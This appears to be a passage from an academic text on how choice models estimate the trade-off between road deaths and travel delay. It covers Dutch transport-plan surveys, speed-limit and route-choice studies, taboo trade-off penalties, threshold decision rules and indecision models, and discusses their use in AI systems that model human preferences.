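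An AI system that always picks the plan with the largest sum can also ignore scale, because multiplying every sum by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Scale does matter when a system predicts how many people would support a plan.

### Minutes per death

In the Dutch model, preventing one death a year raises a plan's sum by 0.79 / 5 = 0.158. Adding one minute to the working day lowers it by 0.52 / 20 = 0.026. The exchange rate is therefore

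(0.79 / 5) / (0.52 / 20) ≈ 6.1 minutes.

The model implies that preventing one traffic death a year is worth about 6.1 extra minutes of travel per working day for every car commuter in the Netherlands.

Both weights are estimates, each with a standard error of 0.07. The simplest way to get a range for their ratio is the delta method, which combines the relative errors:

√[(0.07 / 0.79)² + (0.07 / 0.52)²] ≈ 0.16.

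The standard error of the rate is thus about 16%, or one minute, and the 95% range is 4.2 to 8.0 minutes. This calculation treats the errors in the two weights as uncorrelated, which is a fair approximation when the design varies the attributes independently.

The delta method always gives a symmetric range, but the uncertainty in a ratio is lopsided. The rate rises more if the true weight on time is below the estimate than it falls if the weight is above the estimate by the same amount. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) cites an old rule that the delta method is adequate only when the weight in the denominator is more than 8.75 times its standard error. The Dutch weight on time is 7.4 times its standard error, slightly below this threshold.

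An alternative, the Krinsky–Robb method, uses simulation. A computer draws many pairs of weights from normal distributions around the estimates, divides one by the other in each pair, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. Fieller's method finds practically the same limits here by algebra. It solves

(0.79 − 0.52r)² = 1.96² × 0.07² × (1 + r²)

for r, the ratio of the two weights before conversion to single deaths and minutes. The solutions are 1.12 and 2.14. Multiplying them by 4, because the questions used 20 minutes and five deaths, gives a range of 4.5 to 8.6 minutes.

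Simulation can mislead if researchers report the average or standard deviation of the simulated ratios instead of the middle 95%. In an example by Carson and Czajkowski, the weight in the denominator was only about twice its standard error. The standard deviation of the ratios was 0.82 after 100 draws and more than 12,000 after 100 million, because some draws put the denominator almost at zero. They propose writing that weight as an exponential, which can never reach zero. They were concerned with the weight on money, but the method also works for time. Applying it to both Dutch weights gives a range of about 4.4 to 8.3 minutes.

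So the choice of method makes little difference here, and the rate is probably between 4 and 9 minutes if the model is right. These ranges account only for chance variation in who was sampled and how they answered.

### From minutes to hours

To convert the Dutch rate to total hours per death, suppose, for illustration, that there are 220 working days a year and 4 million car commuters. The rate is then

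6.1 × 220 × 4,000,000 / 60 ≈ 89 million hours per death.

The figure of 4 million commuters is a round number, not a count. Each million commuters adds about 22 million hours, so 3 million would give 67 million hours and 5 million would give 111 million. With 4 million commuters, the range of 4.5 to 8.6 minutes becomes 66 to 126 million hours.

This comes to about 10,000 years, or more than a hundred lifetimes, to prevent one death. It is about 140 times the 628,000 hours that the official US values imply, and far above the rate economists have inferred from American speed limits. By this standard, the imaginary taxi company would have to adopt even its slowest setting, which added 3.5 million hours for each additional death prevented.

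With 4 million commuters, 20 minutes a day adds up to 293 million hours a year. Respondents saw only the 20 minutes a day beside five deaths a year, and probably few of them multiplied the minutes by the number of days and drivers. Some might have answered differently if they had seen the total.

The survey's levels also strongly influenced the result. If commuters had cared equally about the two changes, the survey would have produced a rate of 59 million hours per death (293 million hours divided by five deaths). It would have produced the US rate only if five deaths had mattered to commuters about 1% as much as 20 minutes a day. Because the researchers had balanced the levels in the pilot, a rate in the tens of millions of hours was likely before the main survey began.

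The weight on tax gives another reason for doubt. To the commuters, 20 minutes a day mattered as much as about 159 euros of tax a year. Over 220 days that adds up to 73 hours, so they apparently valued an hour of their own travel at about 2 euros, against the official US figure of $21.80. It seems more likely that they compared "20 minutes" with "300 euros" without working out the yearly hours than that they cared so little about time when judging a national plan. If they didn't work out the hours, the low weight on time inflates the number of hours per death.

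The conversion to single minutes and deaths also assumes that one death counts a fifth as much as five, and one minute a twentieth as much as 20. A survey with two levels per attribute cannot test this assumption. If people hardly notice the first few minutes of delay, they would accept more than 6.1 minutes to prevent a death. If they object to any rise in deaths and pay little attention to the number, one death might count almost as much as five, and the rate could approach 30 minutes per death. A survey with three or more levels per attribute, such as delays of 5, 20 and 40 minutes, could test for these patterns.

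An AI system should be especially cautious about using the weights for changes much smaller or larger than those in the survey. For a plan that changes travel time by about 20 minutes and deaths by about five, the model is at least based on answers to similar questions, but the commuters never judged anything close to a two-minute change in the length of a taxi ride.

### What the model assumes

A weighted sum implies that a large enough gain can compensate for any loss. At the Dutch weights, one death a year is worth about 48 euros of annual tax per car owner. A plan that caused 500 more deaths a year would deserve support if it also cut every owner's annual tax by roughly 24,000 euros. Chorus and colleagues note that choice models have traditionally assumed such compensation is possible. A respondent who would refuse the plan however large the tax cut still contributes to a finite weight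 on deaths, because the formula cannot represent a refusal.

The sum also gives each attribute the same weight whatever the other attributes are. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument against this, "The Additive Fallacy", which holds that the moral importance of one feature can depend on which others are present. The table of paired plans may show a similar dependence. Under the model, the odds of support for the slower, safer plan should be 1.7 times those for the faster one in every row. The actual ratios were 1.9 and 2.8 when both plans reduced injuries, but 1.0 and 0.8 when both increased them. Perhaps people see a plan that causes more injuries as unsafe whatever it does to deaths, but with 99 respondents, the pattern could also be chance.

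Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* sets out the assumption that errors are independent across options and people. The plain Dutch model also treats a person's 16 answers as independent, which is doubtful, since someone who distrusts big government projects will lean against all 16 plans. When Chorus and colleagues allowed for such leanings, ℓ improved from −721.2 to −700.2 with only one more parameter. The exchange rate was still 6.1 minutes, but the standard errors of the two weights rose to 0.09. Fieller's method then gives a range of 4.3 to 9.1 minutes, so the plain model somewhat understated the uncertainty in the rate.

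The weights are also assumed to stay the same whatever the alternative is. People who want to avoid regret may instead judge a plan by the ways in which the alternative would have been better, so a death counts for more when the alternative would have prevented it. Chorus and colleagues could not test this, partly because every plan was compared with the same alternative, the present situation. Using the weights in an AI system that chooses between two new plans therefore requires assuming that they still apply.

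With three or more options, the logit model makes a stronger assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the odds between any two options do not depend on what else is available. This assumption can fail, as in the classic red bus and blue bus case mentioned in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The operator then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The logit model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, although the drivers have no new reason to leave their cars. Similarly, if a planner submitted five nearly identical slow plans and one fast plan, the model would overstate the combined support for the slow ones. This would affect a system that relied on predicted vote shares, but not one that adopts the plan with the largest sum.

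## What rates the studies have found

Economists have used speed limits and drivers' choices of route to measure how people trade lives against time. Their rates are hundreds of times lower than the 89 million hours per death calculated from the Dutch transport plans. Most of the studies report their results in money. Dividing these by each study's own value of an hour gives hours per death, whatever the currency or year.

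### Speed limits

In 1987 the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 states did so. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimated that speeds on these roads rose by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours per life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third.

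Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), shows the steps. From 1982 to 1986, vehicles spent 6.122 billion hours on rural interstates in the states that later raised the limit, and 5,187 people died there, or one death per 1.18 million hours. In the paper's two estimates, a 1% rise in deaths went with a fall in travel time of 0.099% or 0.113%. Multiplying 1.18 million hours by 0.099 and 0.113 gives 117,000 to 133,000 hours saved per additional death.

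Drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, so Ashenfelter and Greenstone found almost no relationship between speeds and deaths in the raw data. They therefore relied on the changes that followed the new speed limit, and used roads and states that kept the 55 mph limit for comparison.

The 125,000 hours is an upper bound on the states' exchange rate, just as choosing the faster setting would set an upper bound on the taxi company's. A legislature would have raised the limit whether it was willing to accept at most 80,000 hours of delay to prevent a death or only 10,000. Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to estimate the rate from the pattern of which states raised the limit, but the results were too imprecise to be much use.

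Treating the bound as the public's rate also requires assuming that legislators knew what they were trading and that their decision matched the preferences of a fairly typical driver and voter. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. A National Research Council report had publicised the effects of higher limits three years earlier, and none of the states later reversed its decision.

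The figure is also an average over the 21 states with usable data. State estimates ranged from −$1.12 million per death in Arkansas, which makes no sense as a price, to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, or about 790,000 hours. A statistical test could not rule out that all 21 states had the same rate and differed only by chance. Only three estimates were statistically significant, and they averaged $2.31 million, against $1.14 million for all 21. If separate teams had studied each state and journals had published only the significant results, the average published rate would have been about 187,000 hours instead of 92,000.

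Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, revised the calculation with more detailed data from California, Oregon and Washington. Counting only time and deaths, the higher limit was worthwhile if the value of a statistical life was below $5.08 million in 2006 dollars. One person's time was worth $15.37 an hour after tax, and the average vehicle carried 1.695 people, so a vehicle-hour was worth $26.05. Dividing $5.08 million by $26.05 gives a bound of about 195,000 vehicle-hours per death. Counting each person's time separately gives 331,000 hours per death, compared with 212,000 for the earlier study.

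The bound fell sharply when van Benthem added other costs of speed. It was $1.96 million, or 75,000 vehicle-hours, when he included injuries, fuel, climate damage and harm to infants and fetuses. Adding the effects of air pollution on adults, which are much less certain, lowered it to $0.87 million, or 33,000 vehicle-hours. These lower bounds depend heavily on how time is valued. When he followed federal guidelines, which value personal travel time at less than the full wage, the $0.87 million bound dropped to $0.08 million, because the other costs nearly cancelled the benefit of faster travel.

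Legislators who knew all this and still raised the limit would have put a very low value on life. Van Benthem suggests instead that they lacked information or were responding to drivers who wanted to go faster. Official documents hardly mentioned pollution or non-fatal crashes, and much of the evidence on pollution and health did not yet exist. For an individual driver, who bears only part of the harm, going faster made sense at any value of life up to $6.02 million. City drivers also gained from faster rural roads without breathing the extra fumes. His results therefore weaken both assumptions needed to infer the public's preferences from the states' decisions.

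Some researchers dispute that there was a trade-off. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, looked at deaths on all of a state's roads. Under the old rules, states could lose federal money if too many drivers broke the 55 mph limit, so police concentrated on interstates. Patrols spent 29% of their hours on rural interstates, where only 9% of deaths occurred. The higher limit freed officers for other work and drew traffic away from more dangerous roads. From 1986 to 1988, the fatality rate fell by 6.15% in states that raised the limit and by 2.62% in the others. Lave and Elias estimated that the new limit reduced the rate by 3.4 to 5.1%.

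If they are right, the states that raised the limit saved both time and lives, and their decision implies no upper bound on the exchange rate. Deaths could have risen on the interstates, as the other studies found, while falling elsewhere. But the states chose whether to raise the limit, so those that did may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Evidence from later increases also suggests a real trade-off. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, associated each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum limit between 1993 and 2017 with an 8.5% rise in the fatality rate on interstates and freeways.

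The states' choice also concerned an unusual set of roads, rural interstates. According to *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, the lower limit added many more hours of travel per death prevented there than on other roads. A state that gave up the limit on rural interstates might well have kept it on roads where preventing a death took fewer hours.

### Route choices

Surveys can estimate a rate directly instead of a bound. *Road Safety Valuation under a Stated Choice Framework* (Rizzi and Ortúzar, 2003) analysed three surveys of Chilean drivers. In one, 342 people imagined driving between Santiago and Valparaíso on Route 68. A typical question offered a 90-minute route with 12 fatal accidents a year and a $7 toll, or a two-hour route with 20 fatal accidents a year and a $5 toll. The survey used numbers of accidents instead of probabilities because many people struggle with small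 probabilities. In earlier research cited in the paper, many respondents could not tell that a chance of 1 in 100 is greater than 1 in 200.

The Route 68 drivers would accept 2.63 extra minutes per trip to prevent one fatal accident a year. The road carried 3.7 million vehicles a year, and each fatal accident killed 1.66 people on average, so the rate is

2.63 × 3,700,000 / (60 × 1.66) ≈ 98,000 hours per death.

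The survey values preventing a death at $612,000 and an hour at $6.24. Dividing the first by the second gives the same result, about 98,000 hours per death prevented. A survey of 94 drivers about Route 5, a busier and more dangerous road, gives 164,000 hours, and a survey about work trips in the city gives 60,000.

In *The Value of Road Fatalities and Road Severe Injuries*, Hojman, Ortúzar and Rizzi returned to Route 68 with a survey of 113 university staff. This survey gave the number of people killed instead of the number of fatal accidents, and added severe injuries. The rate was 102,000 hours per death, close to the earlier result, but it fell to 67,000 when they left out 27 people who always chose by a single feature.

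The largest of these surveys covered 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022), in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, asked them to choose between two 50-kilometre motorway routes that differed in cost, time, deaths and serious injuries. They told respondents that 20 million vehicles a year used each route, and asked them to imagine driving alone and facing the risk that another driver would hit them. Respondents valued preventing a death at €6.19 million and saving an hour at €16.10, which makes preventing one death worth about 384,000 hours.

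Germans valued a life at €7.35 million, 37% more than the French, who valued it at €5.35 million. Measured in hours, the French value was higher, at about 415,000 against 387,000 in Germany, because the French also valued their time less than the Germans did, and that gap was proportionally larger than the gap in the value of a life. Combining a value of life from one country with a value of time from another could therefore give a misleading rate.

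| Study | Calculation | Hours per death |
|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and Greenstone, US speed limits | $1.54 million / $12.33 | at most 125,000 |
| van Benthem, US speed limits, time and deaths only | $5.08 million / $26.05 | at most 195,000 |
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Chilean city trips | $290,000 / $4.80 | 60,000 |
| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Route 68 | $612,000 / $6.24 | 98,000 |
| Hojman and colleagues, Route 68 | $464,000 / $4.54 | 102,000 |
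| Rizzi and Ortúzar, Route 5 | $1.49 million / $9.12 | 164,000 |
| Schoeters and colleagues, four European countries | €6.19 million / €16.10 | 384,000 |
| Chorus and colleagues, Dutch transport plans | 6.1 minutes × 220 days × 4 million commuters / 60 | 89 million |

The speed-limit rows count hours per vehicle, so they are comparable with the surveys, where only the driver's time matters. In the earlier taxi company example, the slower setting adds 870,000 hours of delay per death prevented, so the company should reject it at every rate in the table except the last.

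### Why the Dutch plans give a much higher rate

Nationality does not explain the gap. Dutch respondents in the European survey valued a life at €6.29 million and an hour at €16.40, which also works out to 384,000 hours per death. The rate from the plans, which come from the same country less than four years earlier, is about 230 times higher. It would still be almost 60 times higher if there were only one million car commuters.

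Most of the gap comes from the number of trips. To prevent one death a year, drivers in the European survey would accept a delay of about 1.15 minutes per trip, and the Dutch commuters would accept 6.1 minutes per working day, about five times as much. But the European delay applied to 20 million trips a year, while the Dutch delay applied to 880 million commuting days, 44 times as many.

At 384,000 hours per death, a Dutch commuter would have accepted a delay of about 1.6 seconds a day to prevent one death a year, or 8 seconds to prevent five. The delay in the survey was 20 minutes, so someone with that rate would have preferred the faster plan in every pair that differed only in time and deaths. The commuters did not clearly favour it in any of those pairs. Either people apply a very different rate to national plans, or they don't adjust their answers for the number of trips.

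The Chilean surveys partly test the second explanation. Because Route 5 carries more traffic and its accidents kill fewer people each, preventing one fatal accident there reduces the risk per trip by only half as much as on Route 68. If drivers traded risk against delay at the same rate on both roads, they would accept half as many minutes of delay to prevent an accident on Route 5. The drivers surveyed accepted 2.2 minutes on Route 5 and 2.63 on Route 68. Rizzi and Ortúzar found that a model with a single value per death fitted the two surveys significantly worse than one with separate values, while a model with a single weight per accident fitted almost perfectly.

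They conclude that people pay more for safety on more dangerous roads, as economic theory predicts. But drivers would have given much the same answers if they had responded only to the number of accidents and ignored the traffic. The introduction to the choices gave the number of fatal accidents but not the number of vehicles using the road. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing randomly assigned groups the same road and the same number of deaths with different amounts of traffic. Schoeters and colleagues did state the traffic, but they gave everyone the same figure of 20 million vehicles, so we can't tell from their data whether anyone took it into account.

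The surveys also differ in who bears the risk and the delay. A driver choosing a route gives up only their own time for their own safety, while the Dutch commuters judged delays and deaths across the whole country. Concern for others would explain the higher rate only if people care more about strangers' deaths than about strangers' lost time. Someone who cared equally about both would count more of each, and the rate would stay about the same. People may well care more about strangers' deaths, but neither survey can test this because neither varied who bore the risk or the delay. Experiments that ask people to answer as consumers or as citizens come closer to testing it.

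The levels in the questions may affect the rates most. If respondents gave equal weight to one step in deaths and one step in time, whatever the numbers were, the sizes of the steps would determine the rate. In the European survey, a step was seven deaths or eight minutes, so each death would be equivalent to 8/7 of a minute per trip. Over 20 million trips, that is 381,000 hours per death. The same calculation for the other surveys gives the middle column below.

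| Survey | Rate if the steps had equal weight | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, Route 68 | 139,000 | 98,000 |
| Chile, Route 5 | 278,000 | 164,000 |
| Four European countries | 381,000 | 384,000 |
| Dutch transport plans | 59 million | 89 million |

The estimated rates differ by a factor of about 900, but each is between 0.6 and 1.5 times the rate built into its own study's questions. This could simply be because the researchers chose good levels for those questions. Schoeters and colleagues based theirs on earlier estimates of the values of life and time, and Chorus and colleagues used a pilot. Respondents in the Schoeters study valued life 35% and time 40% above the earlier estimates, so the ratio hardly changed.

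But the rates built into the two surveys' levels are about 150 times apart, so the levels cannot both have matched a single Dutch rate. Respondents in each survey still treated a step in deaths and a step in time as roughly comparable. People would answer this way if they had no settled rate and judged whether a number looked large beside the others on the page. They would also answer this way if they had one rate for their own trips and another for national policy, and each team had found the right levels for its own question.

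Neither survey can separate these explanations, because all respondents in each survey saw the same range of levels. Schoeters and colleagues recommend research on how the levels and the gaps between them affect the results. A new study of the Dutch plans could randomly assign one group to judge 20 minutes against five deaths, as before, and another to judge one minute against five deaths. If both groups had the same underlying rate, the second would favour the safer plans far more often.

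## People who refuse the exchange or decide by rules of thumb

The rates calculated so far assume that everyone has some rate at which they would trade lives against delay, but a person who would never accept more deaths for a faster journey has no such rate.

Suppose 30 out of 100 commuters oppose any plan that increases deaths, and the other 70 are evenly split on a plan that saves 20 minutes a day and causes five more deaths a year. Support is then 35%. A logit model fitted to such answers would account for the low support with a high weight on deaths, and would predict that support approaches 100% as the plan saves more time, although actual support could never exceed 70%. The estimated exchange rate would also be too low for the people who refuse and too high for the rest.

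People may also refuse the exchange in one direction only. Someone might reject every plan that saves time but causes more deaths, yet still be unwilling to give up an hour a day to prevent one more death. This is consistent if the person thinks that causing extra deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. A single weight on deaths can't represent both attitudes.

### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

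Moral psychologists distinguish taboo trade-offs, such as giving up lives for money, from tragic and routine ones. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred things, as when a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary things, as when a driver pays a toll to save time. The taboo covers accepting more deaths for lower taxes, but not paying higher taxes to prevent deaths.

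Chorus and colleagues give the example of visiting a friend who lives half an hour away. If the friend offers to make the trip instead for 20 euros, someone who values travel time at 20 euros an hour should at least consider the offer, but most people would be offended. They also describe experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, in which people who merely read about taboo trade-offs, such as the sale of US citizenship, expressed outrage and became more inclined to volunteer for a good cause.

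Different wording or a larger reward can soften these objections. In a study of organ donation that Chorus and colleagues cite, a payment made people less willing to donate a family member's organs, but a much larger payment made them more willing. This suggests that some people dislike taboo trade-offs without ruling them out.

### Adding a penalty to the weighted sum

Chorus and colleagues represented this dislike as a fixed penalty. With the penalty, their estimate for the Dutch transport plans was

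V(plan) = −1.05 × tax − 0.57 × time − 1.01 × injuries − 0.69 × deaths − 0.44 × taboo.

The last term is 1 if the plan increases deaths or injuries while reducing tax or travel time, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for nine of the 16 plans. The penalty is the same however many such exchanges a plan contains. The constant for the present situation fell from 0.93 to 0.63, so some of the apparent attachment to the status quo may have been dislike of these exchanges.

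The penalty of −0.44 is a little smaller than the effect of an extra 20 minutes a day. Including it lowers the value of preventing one death a year from 6.1 minutes per working day to (0.69 / 5) / (0.57 / 20) ≈ 4.8. With 4 million commuters, the rate falls from 89 million to 71 million hours per death. The plain model had no separate term for disliking the exchange itself, so its weight on deaths included part of that dislike.

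The lower rate applies only to plans that avoid the penalty. Leaving aside the general preference for the present, preventing five deaths a year would justify a delay of up to 24 minutes a day. A plan that caused five more deaths a year would have to save about 40 minutes a day, 24 for the deaths and 15 for the penalty. The model therefore applies a higher rate to plans that give up safety to save time than to plans that accept delay to improve safety.

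Whether a planner should count the penalty depends on what it measures. Chorus and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the discomfort of choosing, which citizens would probably not feel if the government imposed a plan. The same would be true if an AI system chose the plan. But some commuters may think these exchanges are wrong, and they would still object no matter who made the choice. The survey can't separate these two motives.

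### How strong the evidence is

The statistical evidence for a penalty that is the same for everyone is weak. Adding it raised the log-likelihood only from −721.2 to −719.5. Twice that gain is 3.4, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With a standard error of 0.23, the estimated penalty passes a one-tailed test and narrowly fails a two-tailed one. A one-tailed test is defensible because Chorus and colleagues had predicted a negative sign, but the result is borderline either way. They also tried a separate penalty for each kind of exchange and a penalty that grew with the number of exchanges, but neither gave reliable estimates.

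The penalty partly explains an odd result in the four pairs of plans that differed only in time and deaths. The table shows the odds of support for the slower, safer plan divided by the odds for the faster one. With the penalty, the predicted ratio is 1.3 where both plans are taboo because they lower taxes and increase injuries, and 2.0 in the other pairs.

| Effect of both plans on tax and injuries | Plain model | With penalty | Actual |
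|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax, fewer injuries | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Higher tax, fewer injuries | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Lower tax, more injuries | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Higher tax, more injuries | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The new predictions are closer in the first three rows and further off in the last, where only four or five of the 99 commuters supported either plan.

The evidence looks much stronger when the penalty can differ between people, with the log-likelihood rising from −700.2 to −678.1 for two more parameters. Chorus and colleagues assumed the penalties were normally distributed and estimated a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. About a third of people would then have a positive penalty and would like a plan more because it gave up safety for money or time. It is hard to believe that so many people think this way. The penalty more likely reflected other differences between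 commuters, since this version gave everyone the same weights on deaths and injuries.

When Chorus and colleagues let all the weights vary as well, adding the penalty improved the log-likelihood by only 6.6, from −585.6 to −579.0, though the improvement was still significant. This version forced every penalty to be negative, so we can't tell from it whether some people have a positive one. In another version, they found no significant correlation between people's penalties and their weights, which suggests that the penalty measures something distinct from the weights.

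Other signs of a taboo were missing. Commuters did not rate these questions as harder than others with as many trade-offs, and their answers were no more erratic. The data are fairly good evidence that the plain weighted sum leaves something out, but only weak evidence that the missing part is an aversion to taboo trade-offs. Chorus and colleagues say their results need replication.

The case for a taboo is weakest for time, because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that commuters see travel time as an ordinary good. To a parent, 20 minutes a day may mean 20 minutes with the children, which would make the exchange closer to a tragic one. The model also applies a single penalty to both tax and time. Average support for the three plans that gave up safety only to save time was 14%, against 15% in the plain model. For the three that gave up safety only for lower tax, the figures were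 28% and 29%. Neither gap is large enough to show a taboo.

### Two larger surveys about health

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, tested the penalty on much larger Dutch samples. In both of their July 2023 surveys, respondents traded deaths against health insurance premiums rather than time.

In one study, 708 people each answered 14 questions about which medicines insurance should cover, choosing each time between two policies that differed in patient deaths and monthly premiums. The researchers estimated one penalty for policies that raised deaths and lowered premiums compared with today, and another for policies that raised both but had a lower premium than the other option.

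In the second survey, 691 people each answered ten questions about paying to refurbish donor organs that would otherwise be unfit for transplant. The policies differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant, and premiums. Respondents first chose between two policies and then between their choice and the current policy, so they could turn both down.

| Survey | Penalty (standard error) | Value of preventing deaths, plain model | Value with penalty |
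|---|---|---|---|
| Transport plans | −0.44 (0.23) | 6.1 minutes a day per death | 4.8 minutes |
| Health insurance | −0.95 (0.08) and −0.43 (0.05) | €1.98 a month per 1,000 deaths | €0.57 |
| Organ transplants | 0.02 (0.05) | €2.83 a month per 100 deaths | €2.93 |

The insurance penalties are far too large to be due to chance, and including them cut the value of preventing deaths by 71%. But every question set a policy with fewer deaths against a cheaper one, so the penalty always fell on the policy with more deaths. The same pattern would appear if people tended to pick the policy with fewer deaths without paying much attention to how many fewer. The survey shows that a plain weighted sum is misleading, but not that moral discomfort is the reason. Several pre-test participants did express discomfort when trading patients' lives against costs.

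The transplant survey found no penalty on average. Smeele and colleagues suggest that people see the whole subject of transplants in moral terms, so the taboo stands out less. The study was exploratory, and they offered this explanation after seeing the result. When they divided respondents into four latent classes, only one, with about 16% of respondents, had a negative penalty that approached significance. Neither premiums nor quality of life significantly affected this class's choices, so its members may simply have been choosing the policy with the fewest deaths.

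The researchers also set the penalty to zero in any class where it was significantly positive, reasoning that a positive penalty contradicts the theory and probably reflects noise or inattention. This assumption is reasonable, but it means their classes can't be used to tell whether the positive penalties in the transport model were real.

Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty doesn't help with people who reject the exchange or use a fixed threshold. The penalty is finite, so a large enough saving still outweighs it. Smeele and colleagues write that a price per life may be conceptually inappropriate for these people.

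### Thresholds and single features

Some people accept trade-offs but simplify them. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 participants, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that allocates kidneys and to explain each choice between two patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature weight that was not proportional to its size. Three, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Seven ignored small differences, such as two more years on the waiting list.

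When a choice was hard, eight participants decided based on a single feature, such as the years of life that a transplant would add. Four others gave each patient points for favourable features and compared the totals. Some also gave a feature more or less importance depending on other features, for instance by counting child dependents only if the patient was young. One participant who used a rule of this kind to settle a hard case said they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

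Many of the same people said that assigning weights to features best described what they did, though they could rank the weights but not put numbers on them. The interviewers had also picked two of the three comparisons because earlier respondents had found them difficult, which may have encouraged shortcuts. Choosing between two patients is a tragic trade-off, so people may use different rules when one side is only a delay.

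Similar rules would still matter for delay. Suppose a commuter ignores delays of less than five minutes and treats all longer ones alike. A survey that asks only about 20-minute delays would suggest that each minute matters slightly to the commuter, but a two-minute delay, as in the taxi example, doesn't matter to them at all. Including people who decide by one feature can also shift the estimated rate. It fell by about a third when Hojman and colleagues left these people out of their Chilean survey.

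### Models that edit features first

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that can learn such rules from a person's choices. The models have two stages. The first converts each feature into a score with its own editing function, h. The second adds up the scores and compares the options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)].

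Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature i for the two options. If every editing function multiplies its feature by a constant, this is the ordinary logit model. A threshold is a function that stays flat and then jumps, and a feature the person ignores has a function that is flat throughout. The function for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

Cousins and colleagues derive the additive form from a few assumptions. The order in which the options appear must not matter. The probability of choosing A over C must follow from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. The effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each one alone, though they relax this condition to let features interact. They also assume, as a technical condition, that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs in some comparison.

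One of the rules of thumb from the interviews violates the second assumption. Suppose a commuter ignores any difference of less than five minutes. Given delays of 0, 4 and 8 minutes, the commuter is indifferent between 0 and 4 and between 4 and 8, but prefers 0 to 8. Given delays of 0, 2 and 4 minutes, the commuter is indifferent in all three comparisons. The first two answers are the same in both cases but the third differs, so no formula can calculate the third from the first two.

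The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant in two earlier studies of kidney allocation and to five simulated people who followed known rules. They trained each model on 70% of the person's choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90 | 90 | 89 |
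| Logistic (weighted sum) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

The two-stage model predicted real participants' choices at most one percentage point more accurately than a weighted sum did, a small difference given that accuracy varied by five or six points between people. Its advantage was clearer for the simulated people, who were known to use thresholds and similar rules. Either real people rely on these rules less than the interviews suggest, or the rules and a weighted sum usually lead to the same choice.

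The models can still differ in how they represent the same person. For one participant, the two-stage model was right 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%. In both models, the number of dependents mattered a great deal and past crimes hardly mattered. Only the two-stage model showed that going from no dependents to one counted far more than going from one to two. An AI system that used the weighted sum would overvalue the second dependent, and the mistake might show up in few of the test questions.

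People may also care about the reasoning for its own sake. The position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* reports a survey in which many users called it "essential" that an AI system reason as they do when its rationale matters to them. An editing function has a practical benefit for a rate between lives and delay, because people can check it. For example, a commuter can look at a curve that is flat up to five minutes and say whether it is right.

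### Declining to choose

Some people would rather not choose. Researchers often assume that these people find the options about equally good, so they drop the undecided answers or count each one as half a vote for each option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. They let 62 people answer "flip a coin" and made another 60 choose a patient.

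The group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each question. The other group could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30% of its answers. Dropping these answers gave the more popular patient 89% of the votes, while splitting them evenly between the two patients gave 77%. Both figures differ significantly from 83%, so neither method reproduced what people did when they had to choose.

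A forced choice can also exaggerate small differences. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients in need of a kidney who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that one drink a week should decide who gets the kidney. Similarly, a forced choice between plans that differ by one minute a day might produce a large majority for one plan, even if few people think the minute should matter.

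To study why people decline, the researchers gave each possible answer its own score. In the simplest version, people decline when the options are close. If D is the difference in value between the options and λ is the person's tendency to decline, then

P(decline) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^D + e^(−D)).

With λ = 1, the probability of declining is 58% when the options are equal and 27% when D = 2. In other versions, people decline because both options are bad, both are good, they are very different, or neither is better on every feature.

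A larger survey asked each person 40 questions. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the version based on close options fitted best for 29 and the version based on two good options for 22. A neural network fitted best for 30 but predicted poorly for many others. The ordinary logit model, extended to allow for declining, fitted best for only five, and the version in which neither option is better on every feature fitted best for nobody. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers and tested on 20, so some of these rankings are probably due to chance, but they give little support to the idea that everyone declines for the same reason.

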